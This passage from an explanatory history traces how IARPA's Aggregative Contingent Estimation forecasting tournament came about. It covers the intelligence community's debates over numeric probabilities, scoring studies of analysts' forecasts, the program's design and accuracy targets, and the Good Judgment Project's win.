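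Mellers recalls in Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* that she and Tetlock, her husband, decided in the summer of 2009 to apply for an IARPA contract. If she has the date right, they knew of IARPA's interest almost a year before the call. But she was speaking long afterward and may have been thinking of the following summer.

None of this shows that the committee gave IARPA the idea. IARPA may even have influenced the committee, since the report cites a web page that the committee consulted in November 2010, five months after IARPA announced ACE. Or both groups may have reached similar conclusions from the same research, which some of the people involved had written.

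### Blame and the threshold for warning

Tetlock and Mellers wrote a chapter on accountability for the committee's companion volume. It begins with the recriminations over the previous decade's intelligence failures. In their longer article that year, they argued that critics had blamed the agencies first for missing the September 11 plot and then for a false alarm over Iraq, a pattern they called "accountability ping-pong." An agency attacked for a miss can protect itself by issuing more warnings, which leads to more false alarms. When critics then attack it for the false alarms, it warns less often and risks another miss, all without getting better at recognizing real threats.

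Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the ability to recognize a threat from the willingness to warn of one. Suppose analysts give each foreign government a risk score. Scores average 0 for stable governments and 1 for unstable ones, and both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The analysts warn whenever a score passes a threshold. The table gives the expected results for 100 unstable and 100 stable governments. In the last two rows, the analysts are better at telling the two groups apart, so the unstable governments' scores average 2.

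| Average score of unstable governments | Threshold | Correct warnings | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 31 | 69 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 69 | 31 | 31 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 93 | 7 | 69 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 69 | 31 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 93 | 7 | 31 |

In the first three rows, lowering the threshold cuts misses from 69 to 7 but raises false alarms from 7 to 69. Better discrimination can reduce one error without increasing the other. With the threshold at 1.5, it raises correct warnings from 31 to 69 and adds no false alarms.

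Tetlock and Mellers admitted that their curves were speculative, because nobody knew how well the agencies could tell real threats from false ones. They also did not measure whether the agencies' threshold for warning had fallen after September 11. Iraq is an uncertain example of the cycle, since intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. The argument is more persuasive as a reason to score analysts' forecasts, because without scores nobody can tell whether a reform has improved the analysts' judgment or only changed how often they warn.

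Scores would also discourage analysts from exaggerating threats to get attention. If an analyst correctly believes that an attack is 10 percent likely but writes 40 percent, the expected quadratic score worsens by (0.4 − 0.1)², or 0.09. Policymakers would then have to decide for themselves how many false alarms they would accept to avoid a miss, which Tetlock and Mellers suspected many would rather not do. Few politicians would admit to tolerating any risk of missing a radiological attack on an American city, but zero tolerance would mean endless false alarms.

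### The dispute over numbers

The agencies had reasons for avoiding numbers. The National Intelligence Council, which produces National Intelligence Estimates, wrote in 2007 that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend." The National Research Council quoted this and disagreed, arguing, as Kent had, that numbers convey expectations more clearly than words. Analysts could show how firm a number was by adding a confidence rating, describing the quality of the evidence or giving a range, such as a 60 to 70 percent chance of elections before the end of the year.

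Verbal probabilities are also hard to combine. The committee asked readers for the chance that neither of two outcomes happens, when the two cannot both happen and one is "unlikely" and the other an "even chance." If the analyst means 30 and 50 percent, the answer is 20 percent. With words alone there is no definite answer, and even with the ranges ODNI assigned to these terms in 2015, it could be anywhere from 0 to 35 percent.

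Tetlock and Mellers suspected that the agencies also had an unstated reason, which was that vague language protects analysts from blame. They took more seriously the objection that analysts deal with unique events, such as a change of leader in North Korea, and have no similar cases from which to calculate a frequency. They replied that a probability can also express a degree of belief, and that agencies can score these probabilities across many different questions even if each event is unique.

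The worry about false precision is reasonable for numbers in reports, because readers may assume that someone calculated a figure like 70 percent. It is a weaker reason for analysts not to record numbers for their own use.

### A test of real intelligence forecasts

Analysts in one Canadian intelligence unit, which covered the Middle East and Africa, were already attaching numeric probabilities to forecasts in internal versions of their reports, but they left the numbers out of the finished versions. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts, made between 2005 and 2011. Fischhoff's committee had seen preliminary results and cited the Canadian experience in response to concerns about false precision.

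The analysts' average quadratic score was 0.074. A forecaster who knew only what share of the events would happen, and gave that probability every time, would have scored 0.240. The analysts' discrimination improved on this by 0.182, and imperfect calibration cost them 0.016:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

Their forecasts accounted for 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best forecasters in Tetlock's earlier study. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. The analysts were underconfident, whereas Tetlock's experts were overconfident, and Mandel and Barnes found that making the analysts' probabilities more extreme would have improved calibration. The main analysis left out forecasts with unclear outcomes or no numerical probability, but on plausible assumptions, the average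 score stayed below 0.10 when either group was included.

Tetlock and Mellers welcomed the study but doubted that the two sets of experts were comparable. Ninety-six percent of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year, while Tetlock's experts had done worst on questions that often looked five or more years ahead. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many questions were easy. The Canadian analysts also had to defend their work to managers, whereas Tetlock's experts were anonymous. The best teams in IARPA's tournament achieved scores similar to the Canadians' over similar periods.

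These are good reasons not to rank the Canadians above Tetlock's experts, but the working analysts still gave well-calibrated forecasts on the questions their jobs required. Tetlock and Mellers agreed that the earlier study had not shown intelligence analysts to be incurably miscalibrated. The Canadian results come from 15 analysts in one unit, so they cannot show how well the American agencies were forecasting when IARPA designed ACE.

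### What the agencies adopted

ODNI adopted part of the advice on probability. Its 2015 directive attached percentage ranges to the words analysts use to express likelihood, although the National Intelligence Council had rejected precise numbers eight years earlier. But the directive does not require analysts to give their own numbers, and it does not provide for the committee's database, individual calibration scores or Analytical Olympics. ACE, which ran from 2011 to 2015, was the closest equivalent to the Olympics. IARPA had announced it before the committee reported. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, written after ACE ended, describes quantitative estimates as "still the exception, not the norm."

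The call to test structured techniques had little effect. RAND, a policy research organization, later found that the agencies were strongly promoting the techniques but had made little effort to learn whether they improved analysis. An amendment to Directive 203 now requires annual training in the analytic standards but does not require the agencies to measure whether the training makes forecasts more accurate.

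## How IARPA designed and launched the program

ODNI already had an agency, IARPA, that could run the experiments the National Research Council was asking for. The government established IARPA in 2006, according to Harbert in *IARPA's New Director Wants You to Surprise Him*. It works much like DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. IARPA recruits program managers for a few years at a time, and each picks a difficult problem and pays outside teams to compete on it. The teams face the same tests, and each year those that fall behind can lose their funding.

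In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023), Jason Matheny, who started ACE, explained how a manager gets a program approved. The manager pitches the idea to an office director and then defends it through several rounds of review, which Matheny compared to a dissertation defense and a pitch to investors. The manager has to answer a standard list of questions named after George Heilmeier, a former director of DARPA. The questions cover what the manager wants to do, how people do it now, what is new about the approach, who would care, what the risks, cost and schedule are, and what "midterm and final exams" would show whether the program was working. Reviewers want problems that are hard but not hopeless, and Matheny put the right chance of success at roughly 5 to 50 percent.

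IARPA also weighs the pros and cons of keeping each program secret. ACE needed academics, most of whom have no security clearance, and a large crowd of volunteers, so secrecy would have been impractical.

### The two managers

Matheny joined IARPA in 2009 as a program manager in its Office of Incisive Analysis. He had a doctorate in applied economics and a master's degree in public health, had worked at Oxford, Princeton and the World Bank, and had co-founded two biotechnology companies. ODNI (2015) credits him with having "conceptualized, developed, managed" ACE. His name is on all three documents IARPA issued about the program in 2010.

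Steven Rieber, the philosopher who had called for an institute to test analytic methods, later managed ACE. Before that he worked in ODNI's analytic standards group, where, according to the Belfer Center's *Intelligence Seminar*, he created the intelligence community's first joint training course for new analysts and led work on a standardized test of critical thinking. He was still outside IARPA in September 2009, when the National Research Council's workshop list gave his affiliation as ODNI. The Belfer Center's notice introduces him as ACE's manager at a talk on Monday, November 3, a date that fits 2014. He therefore joined IARPA and took over the program between those dates. IARPA cited his research, so it influenced the design, but the 2010 documents do not name him as an author or contact.

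### From a request for ideas to a call for proposals

IARPA first presented the idea publicly on February 1, 2010, in *Request for Information (RFI): Forecasting*, which gave researchers a month to suggest methods for a "possible future" program. IARPA asked for ways to estimate the probabilities of political, social and military events one month to one year ahead. The methods had to be more accurate than individual experts and groups of experts who discuss a question together. IARPA also wanted ways to combine the judgments of large, scattered groups that would be more accurate than the unweighted average, and experiments that would resemble real intelligence work.

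The request has three footnotes. One cites *Principles of Forecasting*, a handbook edited by J. Scott Armstrong, because IARPA did not want responses about methods the handbook already covered. Another cites Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* for the "clairvoyance test," which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the words mean. In examples Tetlock gave later, the question of whether Greece would formally leave the eurozone by May 2013 passes, while a statement that there "could be a lot of instability" in Afghanistan fails. The last footnote accompanies a list of ways to judge a method and cites Rieber's 2004 article on calibration.

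On May 19, Matheny presented a plan to researchers who might bid. *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* (Matheny, 2010) gave National Intelligence Estimates as an example of the forecasts decision-makers request. Matheny said the agencies' forecasts were usually qualitative, individuals or small groups made most of them, and disagreement among analysts generally went unmeasured. All of this was true of the Iraq estimate, but he did not mention Iraq. He told the audience, "this is your chance to alter the course of events," and invited them to criticize the plan.

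IARPA issued the formal call on June 30, with proposals due on August 18. *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (IARPA, 2010) cites Tetlock's book again, this time as evidence that unweighted averages and prediction markets are hard to beat. IARPA also cut the program's planned length from five years to four. In May, Matheny had intended to let the teams choose their own questions for the first year, but under the June call IARPA would choose them from the start.

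Both plans kept working analysts out of the experiment until the final year. Rieber and Thomason had proposed a similar order in 2005. Rieber may have influenced the plans, but the order is also an obvious one for such a test.

### What the teams had to do

The call set three tasks. The first was eliciting forecasts, or getting useful judgments from people. Teams had to ask more than 1,000 volunteers whether or when an event would happen, or how large it would be, and let them update their answers at any time. Each answer could take no more than a few minutes.

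Some questions would be conditional. Intelligence agencies call a conditional forecast a "contingent estimate," which gave the program its name. One of IARPA's examples was how fast the eurozone would grow in 2012 if a certain country defaulted on its debt in 2011. Such forecasts are hard to score because the condition may never be met, and then nobody finds out what would have happened if it had been. IARPA noted that there had been almost no research on how to elicit conditional forecasts.

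The second task was combining the forecasts into one. IARPA thought teams could beat the unweighted average by giving more weight to people with certain characteristics, such as a good record or a particular style of thinking. Suppose three people put the chance of a coup at 80, 50 and 20 percent, which gives an unweighted average of 50 percent. If the first person has been much more accurate and counts double, the average becomes (2 × 80 + 50 + 20) / 4, or 57.5 percent. No study had yet worked out the best weights using detailed data on large numbers of forecasters.

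The third task was communicating the results to people with little training in statistics, the problem Sherman Kent had run into in 1951. IARPA planned to test this too. By the end of the second year, users were supposed to average at least 85 percent on a test of whether they understood a team's forecasts, and 95 percent by the end of the third.

All the teams would answer the same questions, about 100 a year, and send their combined forecasts to IARPA, which would score them against what happened. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) points out that Tetlock's earlier study, by contrast, had no formal competition, and that he had to promise his experts anonymity to get them to take part.

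Each team had to recruit its own volunteers, who could not join another team. This kept practice or feedback on one team from affecting another's results, but it also meant that a team could win by recruiting better forecasters rather than by using better methods. IARPA tried to limit this by asking for volunteers as varied as the analysts in the 16 intelligence agencies, and by warning that methods that depended on one particular group would probably fail inside the agencies. These steps did not remove the problem. Mellers told Luckbox that her team had recruited more people than its rivals, and Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, said that his reputation had attracted better forecasters, though he did not think this was the biggest reason the team won.

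### The ban on money prizes

IARPA refused to consider methods that relied on paying people for accuracy. Teams could pay volunteers for their time if everyone received the same small amount, but rewards for good forecasting had to be things like certificates, medals and pins.

One possible reason for the ban is the prediction market that DARPA had planned after September 11. Tucker (2014) describes its cancellation in *This Is How America's Spies Could Find the Next National Security Threat*. The market's website included a sample question about the assassination of Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. In July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference to attack the project, which Wyden called a "federal betting parlor on atrocities." The market was canceled the next day. IARPA officials would have had good reason to avoid a repeat, but Tucker does not link the cancellation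 to IARPA's decision, and the agency's documents give no reason for the ban.

Another, more practical explanation is that IARPA intended the methods for government analysts, and a system that worked only with cash prizes might have been useless to them. Matheny said in May that rewards should stay within the software or the community of users, which fits this explanation a little better. The ban still allowed play-money markets, and IARPA funded one at George Mason University. Its researchers included the economist Robin Hanson, who had worked on the DARPA market.

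Tetlock's team later reported that its best forecasters did better than its prediction markets. Because of the rule, economists could argue that the comparison was unfair, since the markets did not use real money. Tetlock conceded that the tournament had not shown that his forecasters could beat large financial markets.

### The accuracy targets

The teams had yearly targets for beating the unweighted average forecast of a separate group that the government would recruit. IARPA used the quadratic score for yes-or-no questions. It averaged the score for each question over the whole time the question was open, so being right early improved a team's score.

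In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) reported scores on a scale from 0 to 2, because they added the squared error for "yes" to the squared error for "no." On this scale, always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.50 instead of 0.25. If the government's unweighted average scored 0.30, a team would need a score of 0.24 to improve on it by 20 percent.

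| Year | Target in the May plan | Target in the June call | Score needed under the June call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 percent | 20 percent | 0.24 |
| 2 | 35 percent | 35 percent | 0.195 |
| 3 | 50 percent | 50 percent | 0.15 |
| 4 | 65 percent | 50+ percent | 0.15 or lower |
| 5 | 65+ percent | none | none |

A forecaster who always gave the correct answer a probability of about 61 percent would score 0.30. A score of 0.24 would require about 65 percent, and a score of 0.15 about 73 percent.

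The June targets look the same as the May ones for three years, but the June call set an easier first target for IARPA's own questions. In the May plan, teams would not face those questions until the second year, when they had to beat the average by 35 percent. In the June call, they faced them in the first year and had to beat the average by 20 percent. IARPA did not explain the changes. Tetlock later recalled the targets as 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, which matches neither document.

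Some events were unpredictable regardless of the target. On September 1, 2011, forecasters began estimating the chance of a deadly clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best started at about 20 percent, roughly how often such clashes occurred in a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as time passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Mellers and colleagues report that their trained teams' average score on the question was 1.44, about the same as for a constant forecast of 15 percent.

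### How the participants remember it

Matheny told Statecraft that he became interested in the accuracy of human judgment after reading Tetlock's book. The footnotes from 2010 support his account. In 2012, Tetlock had similarly credited the book with encouraging people in the intelligence community to think about measuring analysts' accuracy.

Matheny also mentioned Iraq in the 2023 interview, but as an example of an expensive decision. He called the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan "multi-trillion-dollar decisions" and said that improving forecasts by one percentage point would be worth tens of billions of dollars. One percent of $2 trillion is $20 billion, but this calculation assumes that better forecasts reduce the cost of wars in proportion. That is a large assumption, and it fails for Iraq if Jervis is right that an honest estimate would not have stopped the invasion. Matheny did not say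 that the mistaken weapons estimate led him to propose ACE. In Washingtonian's *US Agencies Are Using the Web to Pick Our Brains* (2015), he discussed the problem behind the program in terms of experts who forecast poorly, and Mellers brought up Iraq.

Other writers have drawn a much more direct connection. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) attributes the creation of IARPA itself to the intelligence community's embarrassment over Iraq. But IARPA was four years old when it announced ACE, and it also funded research on quantum computers and video search, so it does not look like an agency created to fix bad forecasts.

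Accounts of opposition inside the government are harder to check. In *Superforecasting*, a talk that shares its title with his book, Tetlock (2015) mentioned that senior intelligence officials had opposed the project and that younger staff had pushed it through. The published summary of the talk does not name them. The official case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, confirms that the idea met resistance, but from potential participants and customers. Analysts seldom learn to think in numbers, and some were reluctant to give forecasts that others could score.

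Matheny recalled more support. He said his superiors were not sure the methods would work but "supported and protected this research." He named James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, and two of Clapper's deputies, Robert Cardillo and Stephanie O'Sullivan. Clapper took office in August 2010, Cardillo the next month and O'Sullivan in February 2011. All three arrived after the June call, so they cannot have approved it, though they may have protected the program once it was under way. Tetlock's story could also be true, since he may have meant earlier officials or people elsewhere in the agencies. Some persuasion was still necessary late in the program. In a conversation published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that he and Daniel Kahneman had gone to Washington the year before to explain the tournament's lessons to the National Intelligence Council and the Director of National Intelligence.

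IARPA probably visited Mellers and Tetlock in 2010, as other accounts say, rather than in the summer of 2009, as Mellers recalled. In February 2010, IARPA was still asking whether a program was worth having, and it did not accept proposals until that summer. Mellers also told Luckbox that IARPA took three or four months to accept their application. Since the deadline was in August, that would put the acceptance in November or December 2010, which agrees with Tetlock's statement in December 2012 that IARPA had committed to the teams about two years earlier. Mellers and Tetlock may still have heard about the idea informally in 2009, the year Matheny arrived.

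### The tournament and what followed

IARPA funded five teams, and forecasting began in September 2011. Discover's *US Intelligence Agencies Want to Crowdsource the Future* reported that a company, Applied Research Associates, was launching one of the forecasting sites, although participants often describe all five teams as university-based. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Mellers, won. According to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, the project beat the unweighted average by about 70 percent after two years, while the other four teams struggled to recruit and keep enough volunteers. Luckbox reports that IARPA then stopped funding the others. In its own experiments, which randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions, Good Judgment found that teamwork and training in probability each improved accuracy. It also grouped the top 2 percent of its first-year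 forecasters into elite teams, gave more weight to people with good records, and pushed the combined probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent.

There is weaker support for the best-known claim about the tournament, that these "superforecasters" were 30 percent more accurate than intelligence analysts with classified information. Tetlock traced the claim to a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who relied on classified sources. The comparison was with a prediction market inside the intelligence community, and Tetlock put the gap at 25 or 30 percent. He added that the superforecasters beat his project's own public market by about the same margin. The gap may therefore have more to do with prediction markets than with analysts.

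Thousands of analysts used crowdsourced forecasting tools inside the agencies between about 2009 and 2019, but Matheny told Statecraft in 2023 that he knew of no such effort still running. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed national security professionals to learn why the agencies had not made these methods part of their regular reporting. The three main barriers they found were bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and a lack of knowledge about the platforms. Britain's intelligence community adopted the idea with its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar. Matheny directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018, worked in the Biden White House and then became head of RAND. Rieber was still a program manager at IARPA in December 2020, according to IARPA's *Our Program Managers*.
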